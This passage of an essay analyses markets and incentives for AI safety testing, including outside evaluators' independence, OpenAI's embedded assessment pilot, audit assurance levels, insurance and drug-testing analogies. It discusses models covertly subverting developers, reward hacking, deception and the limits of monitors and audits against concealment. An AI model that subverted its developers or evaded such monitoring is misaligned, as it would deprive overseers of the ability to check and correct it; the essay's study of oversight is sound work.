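Later work has tried to separate safety from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark, which measures what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest about them. UK AISI found in 2026 that newer systems are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that some safety properties get worse as models improve.

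Goodfire's hallucination experiment does fairly well by this standard. Hallucinations fell a lot while scores on general tests stayed about the same, so the improvement didn't come just from making the model more capable. The improvement promised for Silico, models that learn more from less data, would fail because it is itself a capability gain.

### Would the labs have done it anyway?

Vendors often reply, as Hobbhahn did, that they add little to what the labs' hundreds of capability researchers already do. A start-up that finds a slightly better training method may be only a few months ahead of those researchers. Christiano made the same point when he defended RLHF.

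If that is true, vendors also speed up safety very little, unless labs neglect safety techniques more than capability techniques. They probably do, since labs bear only part of the harm their models could cause but keep most of the profit from better ones. A vendor's method for detecting sabotage might arrive years before a lab would have built one, while its method for training on less data might arrive only months early. The reply is stronger for a company that works mostly on techniques like sabotage detection, and weaker for Silico's smaller customers, which don't have hundreds of researchers and may gain abilities they would otherwise lack.

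Another reply is that businesses will use AI anyway, so it is better that they have good tools. Suppose 1,000 businesses use AI agents and each has ten serious incidents a year. A monitor cuts this to four each, and because agents are now safer, twice as many businesses use them. Total incidents fall from 10,000 to 8,000. They would rise only if the number of businesses using agents grew to more than two and a half times its original level.

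That calculation leaves out what the labs do with the extra revenue. Suppose that revenue brings a dangerous future model forward by a week, and a week of safety research would have cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The monitor is worth having only if it cuts that chance by more than 0.05 points. A monitor that labs can adapt to catch sabotage might do much better on this test than one that only catches deleted files, which might fail it. Hobbhahn's argument therefore depends heavily on whether work on current monitors carries over to catching sabotage. A single vendor's sales would probably bring a frontier model forward by far less than a week, so the spillover looks small for most guardrails and monitors.

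Reusing detectors in training is harder to excuse on these grounds. It could make capability research much cheaper and also damage the tools for checking its results, and neither effect depends on how many customers the vendor has. Goodfire can refuse to sell to a lab it considers reckless, but any lab can read how Prasad and colleagues turned a probe into a reward and apply the method to whatever its own probes can detect.

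## Can a tester stay independent of the company it tests?

A lab that uses its own detectors in training needs someone else to check the result. But outside testers can examine only what the lab lets them see, and the lab pays some of them. A tester is independent to the extent that the lab's wishes don't affect what it tests or reports.

Some testers, including a few drug-testing laboratories, have committed fraud for their clients. An AI developer can also influence testers who never falsify a result, through payment, access, control over publication, and the prospect of future contracts, jobs or investment.

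### Payment, access, publication and prospects

Whoever pays for a test usually decides what it covers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but OpenAI still chooses which tests to order. If labs pay for tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but not for checks on whether staff follow the safety policy, paid testers will develop many cyberattack tests and few checks on staff.

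Even an unpaid tester needs access to the company's model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's activations and the ability to fine-tune it. Testers who expect black-box access will write prompts and scoring rules rather than build probes that detect deception from activations, because they couldn't use them.

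Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A deadline that short favours existing tests over ones designed for that model.

Labs have usually given outside testers a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model that staff use. A tester who sees only the model can't examine these procedures and has little reason to develop methods for doing so.

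Limited access can also leave outside testers reviewing a company's tests instead of running their own. To find out how dangerous someone could make its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI itself tried to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the work. Their advice was useful and changed the final tests, but OpenAI still designed and ran them.

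Control over publication affects which questions researchers choose. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing. The contract terms and anything testers discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Even if OpenAI never abused this power, a researcher whose career depends on publishing would prefer questions unlikely to involve confidential information.

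A tester may also hope that the lab will later invest in it or buy it. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, while OpenAI bought Promptfoo and considered buying Goodfire. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that testers may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Testers who once worked at a lab may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell.

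Suppose a testing company can develop either a test of a model's hacking skills or a test of whether a lab's monitors would catch sabotage. In this invented example, each test costs $500,000 to develop, and the lab will pay $1 million for either. The monitor test has a 50% chance of embarrassing the lab, and an embarrassed lab has a 25% chance of cancelling other work that would earn the company $6 million in profit. That risk costs the company an average of 0.5 × 0.25 × $6 million = $750,000, which turns a $500,000 profit into a $250,000 loss. The company will develop the hacking test, even if it would have reported the results of either test honestly.

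Testers sometimes publish findings that are awkward for a lab. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent outside report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development alarmed people in the field. METR, the non-profit that wrote the report, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although labs give it access and free use of their models. The report shows that a tester who depends on labs for access can still criticise them, but it can't show which tests METR or others decided not to propose.

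### Evidence that payment matters

The best evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many plants there must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, 240 of which kept this system.

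For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then remeasured some of the same chimneys and drains to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

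The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the work, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because without them an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have made up the numbers. A central fund for AI testing would need a similar check, such as a second team with access to the same model.

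A study of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while different people paid them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares their ratings before and after S&P switched.

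When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying instead, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. This doesn't prove that the higher ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. But a general correction wouldn't explain why only those bonds' ratings rose.

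A biased tester has more room to favor its client in AI than in either of these businesses. Gujarat has a legal limit for dust and a standard way to measure it, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to report a false number. An AI tester could please a lab by choosing an easier test and reporting the result truthfully.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Later that month OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems the assessors find before they publish them.

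The first agreements, announced in November, differ a lot. The table is based on the parties' own texts, some of them as quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI also has general protocols that cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
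| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected internal evaluations | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's platform |
| Payment | Unclear | None for its risk assessments | None; OpenAI covers computing | Unclear |
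| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | OpenAI's general protocol | One report, covering released models only | Findings as the work goes on, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Escalation | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee; also the committee directly | OpenAI's general protocol |

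Apollo's assessment has the broadest published aim. It is due to test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking these claims requires methods for searching training data and auditing monitors, which few testers have had reason to develop. Demand for new techniques can therefore rise or fall with the access testers get.

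Apollo's redaction terms protect its conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects that conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information, but Apollo wrote only that OpenAI may request this.

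What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers might learn that something is missing but not what.

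Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It has editorial control over its report and will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. But it is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. A lab may use such a model for months to write code and run experiments, and some of the dangers Apollo describes would arise during that time.

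The Safety and Security Committee on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's full findings, which lets Transluce bypass OpenAI's managers. But the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of the two who don't is Paul Christiano, who joined in September. The committee may still act on unfavorable findings, but most of the directors above it also have duties to the company's investors.

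METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI has selected. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It could make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering support than to an independent assessment. A company can help improve a model without being the right one to certify that the model is safe. If OpenAI later cites Goodfire's presence as evidence that its models are safe, that should not be treated as an independent finding.

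### Criticism of the pilot

Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but he considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff helps testers find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about management.

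OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if OpenAI couldn't yet provide it.

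By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), he was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

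Nightingale argues that the access OpenAI has offered is too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to check. If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale seems right about at least two of the four claims, since Apollo can't learn from one part of one model's training what other models did during internal use or whether monitors would have noticed. Chen's reply refers to initial access, so OpenAI may still provide more.

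Apollo had reasons to keep quiet during the dispute, because it became a for-profit company this year and wants labs' cooperation for its research. It complained anyway, which was easier because it had the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, although the terms themselves were confidential under the 2025 contract excerpts. Public complaints are a weak form of pressure, because OpenAI can ignore them and a tester that makes them too often may not be invited back.

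### What testers can do to protect themselves

Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The board currently has three seats. Apollo named Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, as the first mission director.

A mission director can object when the company wants to drop an awkward line of research for a profitable contract, and doesn't have to put investors first. But one mission director on a board of three, or two on a board of six, can't win a vote without support from other directors. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, though it says more safeguards are coming. The board also can't make a lab provide access, and it may never hear about small decisions, such as a researcher choosing the less contentious of two experiments.

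Apollo's separate product team addresses another risk, that evaluators will go easy on a lab that buys the company's products. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it also audited, and ignored signs of fraud. If a lab bought Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, for all its engineers, Apollo's evaluators would know that a harsh report might endanger the sale. Separate teams make it harder for a salesperson to pressure an evaluator, but the same company pays both teams.

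Conflict-of-interest policies require testers to declare payments, investments and family or professional ties. Transluce has a published policy, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilot require conflict disclosures. Disclosure lets readers discount a report from a tester who owns shares in the lab, and it can stop the person with the most serious conflict from leading the work. It does little about conflicts that everybody in a small field shares, such as the hope that a frontier lab will offer them a job.

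A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a lab and a testing organisation. If a lab job pays a tester $500,000 a year more than testing does, and the tester expects to keep it for four years, the job is worth an extra $2 million. If the tester has to wait a year and then works at the lab for three, the job is still worth an extra $1.5 million, so the wait reduces the financial incentive by only a quarter. A wait is better at preventing a tester from taking fresh knowledge of one lab's secrets to a competitor.

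The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has tried to set common terms for outside evaluations with AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions, including access, transparency and independence. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every tester did the same, readers could compare reports, and labs would find it harder to offer individual testers worse terms in private.

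AEF-1 can't force a lab to agree to anything, and it is vague about how much access is enough. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. A lab and a tester could both claim to follow AEF-1 and still have the same argument that Apollo and OpenAI are having.

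Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to reduce arguments about access by organising the work around specific safety claims. The lab states a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. If access is too limited, the evaluator can show this by naming the claim it couldn't check. The lab can still protect itself by making only claims that are easy to support.

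### AVERI's audits

AVERI, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, wants AI audits to work more like financial audits, but doesn't plan to carry them out itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and safety decisions, and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

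| Level | Rough length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
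| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 is currently very difficult and AAL-4 isn't feasible. Apollo's planned four months inside OpenAI are similar in length to an AAL-2 audit, but an AAL-2 auditor has to examine much more of the company than one training run.

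Each level would create demand for different techniques. AAL-1 audits mostly need the evaluations that testers already sell. At AAL-2, auditors must repeat the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. The higher levels need interpretability research and accurate accounts of what every large group of chips was doing. AAL-4 would also need logs that nobody can secretly alter and hardware that can prove which program it ran. Ordinary businesses have little reason to pay for most of these, so audits could support research that the current market underfunds.

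The framework also deals with several of the pressures on testers. Companies couldn't watch the auditors' tests, which would make it harder to train models on them. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

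The main objection is that no company has to buy such an audit. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that AVERI leaves open who will perform audits and on what basis, and argues that the funding must come from an independent source. A large lab could easily pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, but it has more to lose from what the auditors might find.

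In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage said that large companies might demand audits before they buy AI models. That would help, but a business buyer cares mainly about its own losses and might be satisfied with AAL-1. AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers relied on audits. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs.

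### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier labs pay into a common fund that selects and pays assessors. Of the proposals here, this is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. A lab might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite 2025 spending of $19–100 billion for each top company, so each would contribute about $10–50 million a year. Even $10 million would cover up to ten AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate.

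An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund. Assessors would need a track record of red teaming and good security, and would use approved methods. They would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies do in Britain.

A fund would want results that it can compare across labs, so it would create demand for standard evaluations and red teaming that work on every company's models. It could also pay for tests that no single lab would order, such as attempts to show that a lab's monitors don't work. If the managers of the approved list added only methods with a long record, a new way of detecting deception might go years without a customer.

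The main weakness is that the labs would still supply most of the money. A lab that disliked the assessments could stop contributing unless the law required it to pay, and a lab with influence over the fund's rules could block methods it found awkward. Being paid by a fund also doesn't give a tester access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and still has to ask each time it needs more access. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that assessors would need guaranteed access and a protected way to report interference.

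### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would have the government decide what AI systems must achieve and license private organisations to check them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a competitive market of these independent verification organisations (IVOs). AI companies could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get a signal of trust to show customers and more certainty about their legal position.

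Several American legislatures have considered using licensed verifiers to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year.

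Verifiers would need tests for whatever outcomes the government chose. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises a talk in which a speaker presenting Fathom's proposal listed child safety, data privacy, controllability and interpretability. Vendors already sell privacy tools, so a licence requirement would mostly expand that market. Demand for controllability tests, such as whether a model resists shutdown, would be newer and could help researchers who depend on grants.

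AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, which is the system that failed in Gujarat. Suppose five verifiers charge the same fee, but four fail 20% of the systems they test and the fifth fails only 5%. Developers whose systems might fail will choose the fifth, and the other four will lose business until they relax their standards. A government could prevent this by rechecking some certified systems and withdrawing licences, but it would need much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply.

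### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to hire strict testers. It could also refuse to insure a developer that denied those testers access.

Insurers would want techniques that predict how often claims will occur and how large they will be. That means incident records, standard tests that can be repeated every year, and monitoring that shows whether a safeguard was switched on. They would have less use for research on how a model represents deception, unless someone could show that it changed the expected cost of claims.

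The main objection is that insurers know too little about their customers to set a sensible price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers might charge everyone a high premium instead of paying for better tests.

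Insurance also has limits for the largest risks. The earlier technique, which cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, is worth only $50 million a year to a lab worth $500 billion. If the law required the lab to carry $50 billion of cover, the lab and its insurer could lose $550 billion between them, so the technique would be worth $55 million a year to the two of them. For a developer worth only $1 billion that poses the same risk, the same policy would raise the technique's value from $100,000 to $5.1 million a year. Mandatory insurance would change the incentives of small developers far more than those of the frontier labs.

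## What the market for drug-research tools shows

Drug companies have paid outside laboratories to test their products since at least the 1950s. They also buy instruments, laboratory animals and assays, which are standard procedures for measuring things such as how much of a drug it takes to kill a cell. The suppliers get paid even if the drug fails, much as a red-teaming company gets paid even if the model doesn't sell. But regulators require many of these tests, while most buyers of AI safety tools don't have to buy them.

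### Suppliers that depend on research budgets

Charles River Laboratories has supplied laboratory animals since 1947 and is now the largest seller of outsourced safety tests. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to American investors, lists revenue of $4.0 billion in 2025, about 60% of it from drug discovery and safety testing. The filing cites estimates that companies explore 10,000 to 15,000 molecules, and spend up to $2.6 billion, for each drug that reaches approval, so much of Charles River's work is on drugs that never reach the market.

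Charging by the test protects Charles River Laboratories from any single drug's failure, but not from a general cut in research. Charles River Laboratories (2025) reported that revenue from large drug companies and smaller biotechnology firms fell in 2024 because they had become more cautious about early-stage research. Charles River Laboratories (2026) put revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $995.8 million, down 1.5% from a year earlier after adjusting for exchange rates and the sale of a business. The company expects to close or merge about 12 of its more than 120 sites over two years.

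An AI safety vendor that sells to frontier labs faces the same risk but has far fewer customers. Charles River sells to most drug companies, as well as to chemical makers, hospitals and governments, so it can survive losing almost any one customer. A vendor that earns equal amounts from five labs loses 20% of its revenue if one decides to do its own testing.

Some tool companies have tried to earn more by developing drugs themselves. In the 1990s, Incyte sold drug companies access to a database of gene sequences. After public researchers gave much of that information away, Incyte turned to making drugs. American regulators approved its first, Jakafi, in 2011. Schrödinger, which sells software that predicts how molecules behave, developed its own drugs too, but said in November 2025 that it would stop taking new drugs into clinical trials on its own.

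As a made-up example, suppose a tool company earns a $2 million fee for helping a customer find a promising drug. The drug has a 5% chance of earning $1 billion, so its average earnings are $50 million, and developing it costs $30 million on average. If the tool company kept the drug, it would make an average of $20 million, ten times its fee. But it would lose its money 19 times out of 20, which may explain why some companies try this and then stop.

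Interpretability vendors have a weaker version of the same incentive. If Goodfire charges $1 million for a project that makes a customer's model worth $50 million more, the customer keeps nearly all of the gain. A start-up cannot afford to train a frontier model to compete with OpenAI, but it might be able to afford a specialised model for biology or materials. Goodfire already works on such models for its scientific customers, as in its Alzheimer's project. There is no sign yet that it plans to sell its own models, and Resect AI moved in the opposite direction, from models to tools.

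A vendor that built models would compete with some of its customers, who would be less willing to show it their weights. It could instead ask for a share of a customer's sales, as drug-research companies often do, but that would give it a financial stake in the release of the customer's model.

### Cancer trials and the pull of quick results

Which drugs companies develop depends partly on how soon they can show that the drugs work. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show in a clinical trial that patients who take it live longer. This can be shown quickly in patients with advanced cancer, because many of them would otherwise die soon, but it can take decades in patients with early cancer. A company paid for a three-year trial in prostate cancer that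 had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in prostate cancer that hadn't.

Budish and colleagues combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for American patients. They sorted the trials and patients by type of cancer and how far it had spread, which gave them 201 groups. They used each group's five-year survival rate as a rough measure of how long a trial would take.

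Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Roughly 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer hadn't spread, who had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the 201 patient groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

This pattern could have another explanation, such as early cancer being harder to treat with drugs. Blood cancers help test this, because American regulators accept a surrogate endpoint for them, which is a measurement used to predict survival. Doctors count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether the disease has receded, so a trial needn't take longer when patients live longer. Among blood cancers, the groups with higher survival rates didn't have fewer trials. For the deadliest cancers, where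 trials are quick anyway, blood cancers attracted about as much research as other cancers, which suggests that blood cancers aren't simply easier to study.

Society also benefits from getting results sooner, so some preference for quick trials is reasonable. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with publicly funded ones. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. About half of the trials had no funding information, so the exact gap is uncertain. But nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and named a sponsor had public funding.

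Their model gives two possible causes. One is the patent system. A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply before trials begin, so each year of trials costs them a year of protected sales. If a drug takes *t* years to reach the market, the patent covers this share of its useful life:

1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*)

Here *δ* is how much next year's benefits count compared with this year's. If *δ* is 0.9, the patent covers 79% of the useful life of a drug that takes five years to develop, but only 41% for one that takes 15. The other cause is that companies may be more impatient than society. If a company discounts each year by a further 5%, the two shares fall to 48% and 17%.

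The study could not establish which cause matters more. Patents probably matter much less for AI safety tools than for drug research, because the tools' makers mostly rely on secrecy and speed. Impatience matters at least as much as it does for drug research, because venture funds have a ten-year horizon and customers renew yearly.

AI tests also differ in how long they take. A team can test a filter against a set of jailbreak prompts in a day. Testing whether an agent stays honest through six months of unsupervised work takes six months, and by then the lab may have replaced the model. A team could test about 180 versions of its filter in the time it takes to run the slow test once. The cancer study suggests that private funders will favour the filter even if work that needs the slow test would prevent more harm, and that public funders share some of this preference, so grants would only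 partly correct it.

### When a quick measure can stand in for a slow one

A reliable surrogate would make companies much more willing to work on problems with slow results. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life, worth some $89 billion, because of long development times. That figure includes losses from the wait for results itself as well as from companies' bias against slow projects. In AI, a test that gives a model a simulated chance to sabotage an overseer is a surrogate for what the model would do if it could cause real damage. A company can run such a test thousands of times before releasing the model.

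But research aimed at a bad surrogate can meet its target without helping anyone. The medical news site the limbic describes an analysis of 107 cancer drugs that American regulators approved for 188 uses between 2006 and 2017. Only 28% of the approvals were based on outcomes such as longer survival or patients' own reports of their quality of life. Measuring how long patients went without their cancer getting worse, instead of how long they lived, shortened trials by only 11 months on average.

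Doctors can eventually check whether a surrogate predicts deaths. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) shows that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers, it improved mostly among the deadlier ones. This is evidence that the extra research on blood cancers helped patients. AI researchers can compare their tests with small incidents, such as agents deleting files, but they have no record of catastrophes to use. A company could therefore sell a quick test of sabotage for years before anyone learned whether it predicted actual sabotage.

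### How a regulator creates demand for a test

Charles River sells a test for endotoxins, bacterial poisons that are dangerous in injected drugs. The test uses an extract from horseshoe crabs instead of a live animal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of injectable drugs to check for endotoxins and accepts this test, so every such maker is a potential customer. Charles River calls it the first and most successful alternative to an animal test that the FDA has validated.

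Even a good test can be hard to sell without a regulator's approval. An organ-on-a-chip is a device in which living human cells grow along tiny channels of fluid, in conditions meant to imitate those in an organ. A liver chip could show that a drug poisons human liver cells even though the drug didn't harm rats.

Suppose a chip test costs $100,000 and an animal study costs $1 million. If the FDA rejects the chip's results, the drug company has to do the animal study anyway and loses $10 million from the delay. With a 30% chance of rejection, relying on the chip costs an average of $100,000 + 0.3 × $11 million = $3.4 million, so the company chooses the $1 million animal study. If the FDA announces that it will normally accept the chip and the chance of rejection falls to 2%, the average cost drops to $320,000 and the company switches to the chip, even though the chip is no better than before.

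FDA makes such announcements through its qualification programmes for drug development tools. A developer first sends a letter of intent, then a plan for proving that the tool works, and finally the full evidence. Once FDA qualifies the tool for a particular use, any drug company can use it that way without justifying it again. The table gives the numbers that FDA (2026) published for January 1, 2026.

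| Kind of tool | Projects in development | Tools qualified so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect) | 63 | 11 |
| Measures of how patients feel or function | 67 | 8 |
| Animal models | 5 | 1 |
| New technologies, including organ chips (the ISTAND programme) | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 151 | 20 |

By July 31, the total had grown to 160 projects and 22 qualified tools (Deo, 2026, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*). Five of those tools had qualified in the previous 12 months. At that rate, FDA would need 32 years to get through the current projects, though many will drop out. ISTAND had 27 projects but still no qualified tools. When FDA announced that ISTAND would become permanent, only two of the program's eight accepted submissions were ways to assess safety without animals.

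Experts quoted in the Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* say the biomarker programme is under-used and lacks dedicated money and staff. Another likely reason for the low numbers is that a qualified tool helps every drug company, but only its developer pays to prove that it works. The counts also understate companies' use of new tests, because a company can ask FDA to accept a test for a single drug. Since 2022, American law has explicitly let companies submit evidence from organ chips, but Charles River tells investors that regulators still require animal tests for most new drugs.

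A government that endorsed particular tests for AI could create demand just as effectively. If it accepted a way of checking whether a lab's monitors catch sabotage, several companies would probably start selling that check. But the FDA's process takes years, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. A test that needed several years of evidence would be ready only after attackers and developers had changed their techniques, unless regulators qualified a general method and let testers keep updating the tasks.

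### Industrial Bio-Test

Requiring tests can also create demand for false results. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicity studies of chemicals and drugs. At its peak, IBT did 35–40% of all such tests in the country's private laboratories.

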